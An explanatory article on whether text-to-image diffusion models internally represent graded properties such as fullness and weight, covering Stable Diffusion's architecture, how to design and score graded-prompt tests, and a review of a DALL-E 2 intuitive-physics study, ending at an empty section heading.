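# Do image generators represent object properties internally? Testing with graded prompts

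## How a prompt becomes a picture, and what it means to represent a property

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Given the prompt "a half-full glass of water", a good generator will draw a glass with water to about the middle. A person who draws the same thing relies on a notion of fullness that runs in degrees from empty to full and also applies to a bathtub, a bookshelf or a bus. Among the many numbers that the network computes while producing the picture, there may be some quantity that similarly represents how full the glass is. Or there may be no such quantity, and the network may only have learned what pictures of glasses of water tend to look like, since many of those pictures show a partly full glass anyway.

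The wine glass shows why the second possibility deserves attention. According to *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?*, an expert comment on Liverpool Hope University's website, earlier generators drew a half-filled glass every time a user asked for a full one, because most wine glasses in their training images were half full. Windows Central later reported a Reddit user's discovery that ChatGPT's upgraded image tool could fill the glass to the brim. The newer tool may have a notion of fullness that the older ones lacked, or its training set may have included more photographs of brimming wine glasses. Pictures alone cannot show which explanation is right. Telling them apart requires knowing what happens between the prompt and the picture.

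### From words to pixels

Much of the research on this question is about diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture remains. Researchers often study Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are public. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described its design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*.

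A network called the text encoder first turns the prompt's words into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. The first version of Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million pairs of images and captions so that a caption and its picture receive similar vectors. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg, 2025) follows the prompt through CLIP's twelve layers and into the image. The vectors depend on context, so "glass" gets a different vector after "half-full" than after "empty". Some information about fullness can therefore exist before image generation begins.

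The drawing starts from a grid of random numbers, called noise. The seed, a single number that the user can set, determines these numbers, so two prompts with the same seed start from identical noise and any difference between the pictures comes from the words. For example, *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram, 2025) used an arbitrary seed, 1303, for every prompt when testing how well generators draw empty containers and bare tables.

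This grid is much smaller than the final picture. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder restores the picture from it. They did this to reduce the computing needed for training. Training a strong diffusion model directly on pixels could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, even though most of the bits in a digital image record detail that nobody can see.

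The next component is the denoiser, a network that estimates the noise in the current latent. At each step, it takes the latent, the step number and the text vectors as input. The sampling program then removes some of the estimated noise and feeds the result back to the denoiser. Braunstein and colleagues ran 50 steps per picture, while Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used 15 in *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023).

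Training gives the denoiser exactly one task. The training program takes a captioned picture, compresses it, adds a known dose of noise and adjusts the network so that it guesses the noise better. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

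where

- $x$ is a training picture, $y$ its caption, and $\mathcal{E}(x)$ the latent that the encoder makes from the picture;
- $t$ is a step number, chosen at random, which sets how much noise to add;
- $\epsilon$ is the noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $z_t$ is the latent with that noise mixed in;
- $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the text encoder's output for the caption;
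- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser, whose output is its guess at $\epsilon$, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights;
- the double bars with the two 2s mean the sum of squared differences between the true noise and the guess, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pictures, captions, noise and steps.

Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and the denoiser together. Stable Diffusion instead uses the text encoder from CLIP, which was trained separately. This difference matters later for determining whether the text encoder or the denoiser represents a property.

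The formula has no term for fullness, so training can favour a representation of fullness only so far as it improves the guess about the noise. A caption that gives the water level could plausibly improve that guess, because it would help the network locate the edge between water and air in a heavily noised picture of a glass. But captions seldom give the level. Betker, Goh and colleagues found in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper behind OpenAI's DALL-E 3, that captions from the web commonly leave out the number, position, colour and size of things. One of their examples, a photograph of rhubarb in a glass jar, came with the caption "23 (19 of 30) 1200", which gives a network little help with fullness. OpenAI trained a captioning model to write long descriptions for the training images, so newer generators may have learned from better captions than Stable Diffusion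 did.

The text vectors reach the picture through cross-attention, a calculation that the denoiser performs at several of its layers:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each region of the image grid has a query, which is a row of $Q$, and each text vector has a key and a value, which are rows of $K$ and $V$. Learned matrices produce the queries, keys and values. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each region's query matches each word's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores moderate, and the softmax function turns each region's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The region then receives the weighted average of the values. In the half-full glass, regions where the bowl is taking shape might give most of their weight to "half-full" and "glass", while background regions might give it to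 other words. Cross-attention guarantees only that information from a word about fullness can reach the place where the water line must go. We can see from a heavy weight on "half-full" which regions received that information, but not what later layers did with it.

One more setting, the guidance strength, amplifies the prompt. The standard method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they deleted the conditioning input (here, the caption) from a random share of the examples, so that a single network learned to guess the noise both with and without it. During sampling the network makes both guesses at every step, and the program combines them:

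$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

With $w=0$ the result is the ordinary guess for the prompt $y$. As $w$ grows, the result moves further in the direction the prompt had already shifted the guess. Other writers give the strength as $1+w$. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, uses this second scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, and values above 1 push the picture away from what the network would have drawn without a prompt. Stable Diffusion's default on this scale is 7.5, so at every step the program multiplies the difference made by the prompt by 7.5.

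Stronger guidance makes the pictures less varied, and Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram lowered the guidance strength to 5.0 when they wanted more diverse ones. For a property that comes in degrees, stronger guidance may also exaggerate the level in the prompt. In a toy example with three classes of points, Ho and Salimans show that it drives each class away from the other two, and something similar could happen to "half-full" and its neighbours on the scale. A comparison between levels of fullness therefore needs the same guidance strength throughout, as well as the same seed.

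After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass. The decoder never receives the prompt, so the latent must already determine whether the glass is half full or full.

Newer generators have the same overall structure but use different components. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system whose text encoder is a complete vision-language model, a network trained on both pictures and text. Its denoiser is a transformer that processes text and image together in one stream, whereas Stable Diffusion uses separate cross-attention layers. The model in *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) has a similar architecture but a different training objective, flow matching, in which the network learns the direction from noise to picture. A stronger text encoder could well encode more information about fullness than CLIP does, and findings about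 Stable Diffusion may not hold for these systems.

### Pictures as tokens, and closed systems

Some image generators produce a picture much as a language model produces text. A language model is usually autoregressive, meaning it predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from the tokens before it. The same procedure can produce pictures once an encoder has turned them into tokens. In *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025), a picture of 384 by 384 pixels becomes 729 tokens from a finite vocabulary. The model predicts these tokens in sequence from the prompt, and its activations at those tokens then guide a diffusion model that adds the fine detail. *MANZANO* (2025), which presents another such hybrid, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o as a case of image generation inside an autoregressive language model. A test for fullness in such a system would examine the activations of the language model and of any diffusion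 model attached to it.

Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of most commercial image generators. OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 model of April 2026 uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers training data and safeguards but gives no architecture. The image network may also receive a different prompt from the one the user typed. For DALL-E 3, Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand short prompts into detailed descriptions. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that adds reasoning and web search to the process, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). If such a product draws a perfect half-full glass, a language model may have specified the water level beforehand. Studies of internal representations therefore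 rely on open models, even though these are often older and weaker than the products people use.

### Readable, used, reusable

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg use "internal representation" broadly, for any of the model's intermediate activations, the numbers that a network computes in its inner layers while it processes an input. In that sense every network has representations, and the question about fullness would have no bite. A narrower sense serves better. An internal representation of a property is a pattern in the activations that passes three tests:

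1. **Readable.** A simple rule can recover the property from the activations. In practice the rule is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict the property.
2. **Used.** The network relies on the pattern to make the picture, so that a deliberate change to the pattern changes the picture in the predicted way.
3. **Reusable.** The same pattern serves for many objects: what stands for "full" in a glass also stands for "full" in a bathtub.

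A network can pass one of these and fail another. Some older generators, for example, drew a half-filled glass for the prompt "a full glass of wine". The text vectors for "full" and "half-full" differ because the words differ, so a probe on the text encoder could almost certainly tell them apart. Fullness was therefore readable, but the picture didn't reflect it. The example also shows that a probe's success means little when the prompt names the property outright.

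Braunstein and colleagues avoided that weakness. Their prompts were single nouns such as "bear", and their probes predicted how people had rated the object on questions like "is it dangerous?" or "is it lightweight?". The probes did well on nouns that had not been used to fit them, so the property is readable here, and there is some evidence that the same pattern represents the property across many objects. But Braunstein and colleagues read the activations without altering them, so their results can't show whether the network uses the property. A denoiser can draw a convincing bear from what bears look like, and a rating of danger may be readable from the activations only because CLIP learned it from captions. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg kept the prompt and the starting noise fixed, changed only the activations that carried their property (depth in the scene), and checked whether the picture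 changed to match.

A network can also use a pattern for one kind of object without reusing it for others. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, points out that people usually fill a mug to the top and a wine glass only partway. The post is weak evidence about how any generator works, but it suggests a hypothetical case. Suppose a researcher can raise and lower the coffee in a mug by changing a pattern in the network, but the same change has no effect on the wine in a wine glass. The pattern would then control the level of coffee in mugs, and calling it a representation of fullness would claim too much.

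A property can fail the first test and still be represented, because a probe can miss it. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg mention an earlier study in which Kim and colleagues found that another diffusion model represented depth in a complex, non-linear form. A linear probe, which only adds up activations with fixed weights, may miss a property stored this way even if the network depends on it for every picture. A negative result from a simple probe is therefore weaker evidence than a positive result from an intervention.

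### Surface statistics

The rival explanation is that the network has learned only surface statistics, which are regularities of pixels, local patches and word-image pairings that it can reproduce without representing the property behind them. For the half-full glass, these might include a pale ellipse across the middle of the bowl, a slight distortion of the background below it, and the fact that both tend to accompany the words "glass of water". A network that had learned only these would draw the glass correctly, but it would have trouble when a prompt asked for something that differed from the usual pairing. Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram suspect that this is why generators put things on a kitchen shelf that the prompt calls empty. Most photographs of kitchen shelves show full ones, and captions rarely mention what is absent.

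The phrase "surface statistics" comes from a dispute over whether language models merely aggregate such statistics from text or also form internal models of the world, as some experiments suggested. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg applied it to images when they asked whether Stable Diffusion memorises correlations between pixel values and words or learns something about the objects and scenes it draws.

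Surface statistics and representation differ mainly in how much one learned pattern covers. A representation of fullness, if a generator has one, also came from the statistics of its training images, because the network had nothing else to learn from. At one extreme, a network stores something close to individual photographs of half-full glasses. A slightly more general network has a separate pattern for each pairing of object and word, such as "full mug" and "full wine glass". A broader pattern might cover the level of liquid in any drinking vessel, and a still broader one might cover any container of liquid. At the other extreme, a single pattern might link a full glass with a full bookshelf and a full bus. There is no obvious point in this range where surface statistics stop and representation begins.

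The results of the three tests are also a matter of degree. A probe predicts fullness with more or less error, an intervention moves the water line by more or less than expected, and a pattern found on glasses works for some share of other objects. A network may also represent some properties more broadly than others. It could have a broad pattern for age, which captions often state and which is visible in faces, buildings and cars, but only scattered patterns for fullness. To give a useful answer to whether the model represents fullness, a researcher must first specify the objects, the levels of fullness, and how large an error would count as failure.

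## How to design and score a graded-prompt test

In a graded-prompt test, a researcher requests the same scene several times, changing only the degree of one attribute, and measures how closely the pictures match the requested degrees. The prompts might specify a glass that is 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent full. Because the test uses only the generated pictures, researchers can run it on closed commercial systems as well as open models, but it gives only indirect evidence about a model's activations.

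### Choosing an attribute and a scale

The attribute needs a visible effect that someone can measure. The prompts of Chen, Chakka and Ghadiyaram include good and bad candidates. A viewer can easily check whether a cup is filled to the brim with coffee, but a gas cylinder filled with propane looks exactly like an empty one, so no picture of it could count as a success or a failure. Weight itself is also invisible, so a test has to measure an effect such as the dent a ball makes in a mattress.

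The researcher should decide in advance what each degree in the prompts means. "Half full" could refer to height or to volume. The two agree in a straight-sided tumbler, but a cone-shaped cocktail glass holding half its volume is filled to 79% of its height. A picture that was right by volume would therefore be 29 percentage points too high if scored by height.

The scale can use percentages, named stages ("empty", "half full", "brimming"), comparatives ("fuller than") or degree words ("slightly", "very"). Percentages are the easiest to score because they state the amount. But captions seldom contain them, and a generator that handles numbers badly could fail the test for that reason alone. Named stages are probably more common in captions, but there are only a few, and the generator could have learned each from a separate set of photographs. The series is therefore worth running in both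 wordings. If the pictures follow "three-quarters full" but not "75 percent full", the problem is probably how the system handles numbers.

Comparatives need something to compare with, such as a second glass in the same picture. One user in the forum thread *Why Can’t ChatGPT* asked for several glasses, each with more wine than the rest, and also tried millilitre marks. Neither approach produced a full wine glass. The user finally got one by exaggerating grossly, which may work for someone who wants one picture but doesn't produce a scale.

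### Degree words

Degree words are the most natural way to write a scale, but they are also the hardest to score. Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) point out in *Measured Sliders* that "slightly brighter" gives the direction of a change but not its size.

Psychologists have tried to attach amounts to such words since the 1950s. Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that some adverbs multiply the psychological value of an adjective:

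$$v(\text{adverb + adjective}) = c_{\text{adverb}} \times v(\text{adjective})$$

Here $v$ is the strength that people perceive in a word or phrase, and $c$ is a number specific to the adverb. Cliff tested the rule on ratings from an earlier study, found that they supported it, and later published a journal article, *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959). If the rule held everywhere, a researcher could measure $c$ once for "slightly" and "very" and use the same words for glasses, bathtubs and bookshelves.

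One difficulty with this is that the amount also depends on the object. Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, had 30 people estimate the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers from descriptions such as "extremely expensive", using 40 different adverbs. Longer and rarer adverbs drew higher prices, but length and rarity explained only 1.5% of the variation in the (logarithmic) prices. The full model, which also allowed for differences between people and between objects, explained 72%. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since people expect a laptop and a coffee maker to have different prices. Still, it implies that "very full" may mean different levels in a wine glass and a tumbler, so a generator that drew them differently might be following ordinary usage.

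The other difficulty is that some scales have ends. The linguists Kennedy and McNally distinguish closed scales, such as fullness, which has a maximum, from open ones, such as weight, which has none. Nouwen (2024), in *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers*, explains that "completely" and "almost" need a maximum, which is why a rod can be completely straight but not completely wide. So a test can use "almost full" as a level, but not "almost heavy". A multiplier can also give impossible values near a maximum. If "full" meant 90 percent and "very" multiplied it by 1.2, a very full glass would be 108 percent full.

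A researcher could also borrow a method from Nouwen's article. In a survey, 61 people read sentences such as "It's terribly warm today", imagined a spring day in New York, and moved a slider to the temperature that the sentence suggested. The same procedure with a drawing of a glass would show what level people mean by "fairly full", and how much they disagree. The results could be disappointing, because Nouwen mentions in an abstract on Cliff's rule the surprising finding that intensifiers seem to have no meaning of their own in experiments.

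Language models add another problem, because newer generators use them to encode or rewrite prompts. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku to increase the share of time architects spend on innovation, using ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". The ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave 45%, and the two strongest words gave 70%. The answers still followed the intended order fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.845. When the prompt also stated a current share of 75%, all ten words gave a median of 80%. These results come from one model and one task, and Tabach chose the word order without checking it against human judgments. Even so, if a prompt rewriter behaved this way, several levels of an image test would become the same before they reached the image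 network.

Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*, compared 11 language models with human raters. The questions first stated, for example, that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then presented statements like "A 110 cm plant is slightly tall". Most models treated strengthening words like "very" much as people did. For weakening words like "slightly", people's agreement peaked partway up the scale, around 110 cm in one example, and fell for taller plants, while the models' agreement kept rising with height. The same error with fullness would mean accepting a picture of a brimming glass as "slightly full".

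*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) also offers weak evidence from image generation. It includes a rule that adding "slightly" or "a little" to a modifier is unlikely to change the picture meaningfully. For these reasons, percentages or named stages make a better main scale, and degree words can supplement it once people have placed them on a slider.

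### Objects, seeds and numbers of pictures

The researcher then combines every level with every object and generates many pictures for each combination, or cell. Five levels, eight objects and 20 seeds give 800 pictures. The test needs several objects because success on tumblers alone could come from a pattern that covers only tumblers. The set should include an object that is usually shown at one level, like the wine glass, and some that look nothing like a glass, such as a bathtub or a bookshelf. The rest of the prompt should stay the same, since a brighter kitchen or a different camera angle could move the apparent water line.

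Using the same seeds at every level removes much of the variation that comes from the starting noise. If one seed tends to produce a tall glass seen from above, it will probably do so at both 25 and 75 percent, so the researcher can compare the two pictures directly. The match isn't perfect, because changing one word can rearrange the whole scene.

Each prompt needs many pictures because any one picture may be right by luck. Suppose the fill level varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of 20 pictures has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is small enough to tell 25 percent from 50. With one picture, the error is 15 points. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) generated one picture per system for each of 48 prompts. That may be enough to compare systems broadly, but it would be far too few to estimate a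 fill level. The individual measurements also need checking, since an average of 50 percent could come from glasses that are all half full or from equal numbers of empty and full ones.

Pictures in the same cell are not independent evidence about objects in general. Tabach ran each prompt 30 times and warned that p-values computed as though the runs were independent overstate the significance. Chen, Wei and Yin handled repeated seeds with a clustered bootstrap. They redrew their data 10,000 times, keeping pictures with the same content together, and recorded how much the result varied. A test of fullness would group pictures by object, so eight objects would be a small sample no matter how many pictures there were of each.

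### Measuring the pictures

A human rater should not know which level the prompt specified, because someone who expects a three-quarters-full glass may see one. Ideally, raters see the pictures in random order and are asked "how full is this glass?" instead of "is this glass three-quarters full?". Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, did something similar with pictures of clocks. Three annotators independently read the time on each clock, and the researchers compared the readings with the requested times. A clock counted as correct if both hands were within 6 degrees, which is one minute for the minute hand and 12 minutes for the hour hand.

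Scores based on a pass mark of this kind need to be compared with the score of a generator that ignores the request. Güzelant and colleagues also tested fractions of round objects such as pizzas, with a tolerance of 0.10, and ordinary pretrained generators scored roughly 20%. If the requested fractions were spread evenly between zero and one, a generator that always drew half a pizza would also score 20%.

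A judge model is cheaper than human raters but may be worse at the judgments this test requires. Betker and colleagues used GPT-V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and found it no better than random at judging prompts that involved counting. They also instructed it not to nitpick and to accept objects that were generally right. Those instructions are reasonable for checking whether a picture contains a glass, but they would work poorly for distinguishing a glass that is 60 percent full from one that is 75 percent full. A judge might also share the generator's biases and label a brimming wine glass half full. The researcher can check for this by testing the judge on computer-rendered glasses with known fill levels, including unusual ones. Güzelant and colleagues used two vision-language models and a separate clock-reading network, and compared them with the human annotators.

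The grader must also ask the same question about every picture in the series. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models*, one model wrote the grading criteria and a different model applied them. But the first model adapted the criteria to each picture after seeing it, which would make the levels of a graded series hard to compare.

Some attributes can be measured directly from pixels. Chen, Wei and Yin measured lighting direction as the average brightness of the right half of the picture minus that of the left half. For a glass of water, a program could find the water line and divide its height by the inner height of the glass, although foam and reflections would cause errors. Direct measurement also makes it easy to check whether other properties stayed the same, as they should. In one comparison, Chen, Wei and Yin gave the generator FLUX.1-dev an ordered series of prompts about lighting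 direction. The average rank correlation was high, at 0.824, but lighting direction changed by 1.12 units of natural variation on average, while the most affected of five other properties changed by 1.53.

A second scorer is a further safeguard, especially when a researcher has tuned the generator or the prompts against the first. *ScoreDial* (2026) steers a generator with a predictor of human ratings and checks the result with a separately trained "auditor". For each seed, it compares the auditor's readings at requested values of 0.1 and 0.9. A rival method, MPGD-flow, reached the requested values according to the first predictor, but on every attribute it moved the auditor's reading less than ScoreDial did.

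### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher requests five fill levels for a tumbler and a wine glass, and each number is the measured level averaged over many seeds.

| Requested fill (%) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler, measured (%) | 3 | 27 | 49 | 74 | 96 |
| Wine glass, measured (%) | 4 | 25 | 38 | 41 | 43 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether the pictures are in the right order. Without ties, it is

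$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of levels and $d_i$ is the difference between the rank of a requested level and the rank of the measured level. Both objects are in perfect order, so every $d_i$ is zero and $\rho = 1$ for both. With five levels, a random order would also achieve this once in 120 tries. Swapping two neighbouring levels still leaves $\rho = 0.9$. Chen, Wei and Yin count a series as monotone if $\rho$ exceeds 0.8, so a five-level series with one such swap would pass.

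The slope of a fitted straight line measures how much the picture changes when the request changes:

$$b=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

where $x_i$ is a requested level, $y_i$ is the measured level, and the bars mark averages. For the tumbler, $b = 5825/6250 \approx 0.93$. For the wine glass, $b = 2350/6250 \approx 0.38$. Raising the request by 10 points therefore adds about 9 points to the tumbler and 4 to the wine glass. Even the slope hides part of the pattern, because the wine glass doesn't respond evenly. Its slope is 0.68 between 0 and 50 percent and only 0.10 between 50 and 100. It follows the request at first and then saturates a little above 40 percent.

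A simple transfer score divides the slope for the new object by the slope for a reference object:

$$T=\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{reference}}}=\frac{0.376}{0.932}\approx 0.40$$

A score of 1 means that the new object responds as strongly as the reference, and 0 means that it doesn't respond at all. The reference object must follow the scale, since two equally unresponsive objects would also score 1. The score also misses constant errors, so a wine glass that was always 20 points too full could have $T = 1$. The average absolute error includes these errors, and *AttriCtrl* (2025) uses the same measure for its graded series. Here the average error is 2.2 points for the tumbler and 21.4 for the wine glass.

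### Three stronger tests

Harder tests use cases for which a generator is less likely to have learned a separate pattern.

One test is whether the scale transfers to new objects. The researcher establishes the scale on tumblers, then writes down a prediction for other objects before generating pictures of them. A model trained on the web has probably seen every common container, so strange ones are more informative. There are probably few photographs of a hollow glass chess piece a quarter full of milk. If the pictures still follow the scale, the pattern extends beyond ordinary glasses. If they don't, the generator may just be bad at drawing hollow chess pieces, so the researcher should first check that it can draw an empty one.

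Another is the held-out level, a degree missing from training. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described a similar case. He held that our simple ideas are copies of earlier impressions, but allowed one exception. Suppose someone has seen every shade of blue except one, and all the other shades are laid out from darkest to lightest. Hume thought this person would notice the gap and could imagine the missing shade. The person would be using the order of the shades to work out one they had never seen. Similarly, a generator that had learned fullness from glasses at 0, 25, 75 and 100 percent might be able to draw one at 50 percent.

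In Hume's example we know which shade is missing, but nobody knows which fill levels are missing from the billions of web images used to train a generator. Even for an unusual request such as 37 percent, the training set surely contains glasses filled to about that height, most of them with captions that don't mention the level. The model may have learned the picture without learning to connect it with the number. Researchers can be sure that a level is new only if they control the training data, as Güzelant and colleagues did when they tested fractions absent from their training set. With an ordinary generator, researchers can still check whether the glasses drawn for 30, 37 and 45 percent are filled to different heights or cluster around a quarter and a half full. Clusters would suggest a few stored levels, while separate heights would show that the output is finely graded, though the generator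 might have seen all of those heights in training.

The third kind of test checks joint consequences. If a network represents weight, changing an object's weight should affect other things in the scene. A heavier ball should make a deeper dent in a mattress, even though the prompt never mentions a dent. The prompts should specify the same plain ball and change only its weight in kilograms. If the 20 kg ball comes out as a bowling ball or a kettlebell, the picture should not count as a success, because the generator has added a prop that signals weight. The same balls on a concrete floor provide a control, because no dent should appear at any weight.

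This test is more demanding for weight than for fullness. A straw in a glass looks bent at the water's surface, so the bend should rise with the water. But almost every photograph of a straw in water shows the bend and the surface together, so a network could reproduce the combination as a local pattern. In the mattress scene, the cause of the dent is invisible, and only something the system has learned about weight links the number of kilograms to the dent. The system may still have learned only a fairly narrow association between "heavy" and sagging surfaces, so it is better to test several different consequences of weight than one.

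### Confounds

The most serious confound is prompt rewriting by a language model, which can make the pictures much better without changing the image network. When Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand a set of test prompts, the share of DALL-E 3's pictures that the judge marked correct rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The judge saw the original prompts in both cases.

Rewriters also differ in how they handle degrees. *i1* (2026), which describes an open text-to-image model, instructs the rewriter to turn vague concepts into concrete physical properties, so it might replace "nearly full" with "water one centimetre below the rim". *Lens* (2026), from another such project, forbids added details that soften, intensify or reinterpret the request. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) adds a chain of reasoning to the rewriting, with special attention to attributes such as size and quantity. In the mattress test, a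 rewriter could add that the heavy ball sinks deep into the bed. The picture would then show the right dent, but the knowledge about weight would have come from the language model. The researcher should switch rewriting off if possible, or at least record the rewritten prompts and check them for the answer. If a closed system allows neither, the researcher can test it only as a whole.

Ambiguous wording can make a correct picture look like a failure. Another user in *Why Can't ChatGPT* argued that a full glass of wine is a half-full glass, because that is how restaurants pour it. This convention could partly explain why the wine level in the worked example stopped rising near 43 percent. Asking for a glass "filled to the brim" or with "no space left above the wine" would remove much of the ambiguity. If the level still stopped near 43 percent, the convention would be a poor explanation.

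Selecting which pictures to show is a particular problem in published examples. Betker and colleagues state that their illustrations of rewritten prompts show the best of four pictures. If a generator gets the level right in a quarter of its pictures, the best of four will be right 68% of the time. A test should therefore keep every picture, including those in which the glass is missing or can't be measured, and report how many there were.

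Finally, once a failure has spread online, as happened with the wine glass, new training data may contain pictures and discussions of it, and developers may train on it deliberately. Improvement on that one prompt is then weak evidence of improvement on fullness in general. Comparing results on the famous prompt with results on little-known prompts of similar difficulty partly guards against this problem. Keeping part of the test set private also helps, although prompts sent to a commercial system are no longer entirely private.

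### What the results can show

If the pictures don't follow the scale for any object, the system fails to turn those prompts into the right degrees of fullness. Fullness could still be readable from the activations without the system using it. The system may also draw "half full" correctly but fail on "50 percent". Failure across several wordings and many objects makes a usable representation less likely, but it doesn't identify which part of the system is responsible.

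In the worked example, the levels are in the right order for both objects but saturate for one, which shows that the prompt affects the level and that the effect depends on the object. The generator could have a separate pattern for each object, or a single representation of fullness that a strong habit overrides in wine glasses. Both explanations predict the same five numbers. To separate them, a researcher would have to look inside the network, or at least test whether the saturation disappears when the same wine glass contains sand or marbles.

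Slopes near 1 on many ordinary objects show that the prompt reliably controls the output. A large collection of learned pairings could produce the same slopes, especially if the levels are common ones. The collection would need to cover far more cases to handle strange containers, intermediate levels and consequences the prompt doesn't mention, so success on these makes it more likely that the system has a broad pattern for the attribute. How much more likely depends on how improbable the pictures would be without such a pattern, which is hard to estimate when the training data are unknown.

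Even the best result doesn't show where that pattern is or what form it takes. It could be in the prompt rewriter, the text encoder or the denoiser. The network might also produce equally good pictures using different activations for each object, in which case the behaviour would transfer between objects without a shared internal pattern.

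## What graded prompts have shown so far

Researchers testing attributes such as weight and fullness have mostly compared just two levels, such as heavy and light. Longer series exist for the number of objects, where the levels are easy to name and count.

### Heavy balls and unstable towers

Kramer, Schwettmann and Sinha (2023), in *Intuitive Physics in Text-Conditional Image Generation*, tested DALL-E 2, a diffusion model that OpenAI released in 2022. They asked it for "a stable tower of Jenga blocks" and "an unstable tower of Jenga blocks", and for a smooth red ball on a bed that was either lightweight or heavy. Each of these two experiments used 80 generated pictures and 10 photographs of real towers or balls. People recruited online saw the two kinds of picture mixed together and rated stability or weight from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings:

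| | Unstable or light | Stable or heavy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, DALL-E 2 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Towers, photographs | 4.2 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Balls, DALL-E 2 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Balls, photographs | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

The last row of the table swaps two numbers that the authors probably printed in the wrong order. The paper gives 3.3 for the real heavy balls and 5.0 for the real light ones, but 7 meant "very heavy" and, according to the discussion, people could tell the real balls apart.

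Kramer and colleagues' suggestion that DALL-E 2 doesn't represent differences in mass seems too strong. They based it on a test that compares the two whole distributions of ratings for the generated balls, which gave p = 0.096, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same test gave p = 0.003 for the towers, yet the gap between the average ratings was 0.5 in both experiments. As a share of the gap between real objects, the gap was slightly larger for weight (29%) than for stability (23%), if the correction above is right. Each picture also received about nine ratings, which aren't independent of one another, so both p-values make the differences look more certain than they are. The safest reading is that both pairs of prompts changed the pictures weakly, if at all.

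The paper gives a further reason to discount the result for towers. Raters may have been responding to loose blocks on the floor and not to the structure itself. DALL-E 2 may have learned that pictures captioned "unstable" often contain fallen blocks, much as it might draw a kettlebell when asked for something heavy. As evidence, the paper cites the very similar distributions of ratings for the two prompts, but these don't show what the raters were responding to. Researchers could check this by cropping out the floor and collecting new ratings.

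With only two levels, the experiment can't show whether the generator represents a property on a scale. A generator with one stored pattern for "heavy", another for "light" and nothing in between could still produce a large difference between the two.

Kramer and colleagues got better results for refraction and shadow. They photographed a glass sphere in 40 scenes, erased the part of the scene visible inside the sphere, and had DALL-E 2 fill the hole from the prompt "glass sphere". For shadows, they photographed an object on a desk with a light to its left or right and erased the area around the object. People rated how physically correct each picture looked. In both experiments, the photographs averaged 5.1 and the generated versions 4.7. The researchers concluded that DALL-E 2 handles optics better than physical dynamics.

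The two halves of the study are hard to compare, though. In the optics experiments, the rest of the photograph already showed the scene and the direction of the light, and the prompt did not name a degree of any property. DALL-E 2 had to continue a picture consistently, whereas for the ball it had to show "heavy" by drawing a dent. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that people may be poor judges of shadows and refraction. Raters could see differences in stability and weight in photographs of towers and balls, but the study had no such check for optics, because they never saw a sphere or shadow that was deliberately wrong. It is therefore unclear whether a score of 4.7 reflects accurate pictures or errors that the raters missed.

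### Empty and full

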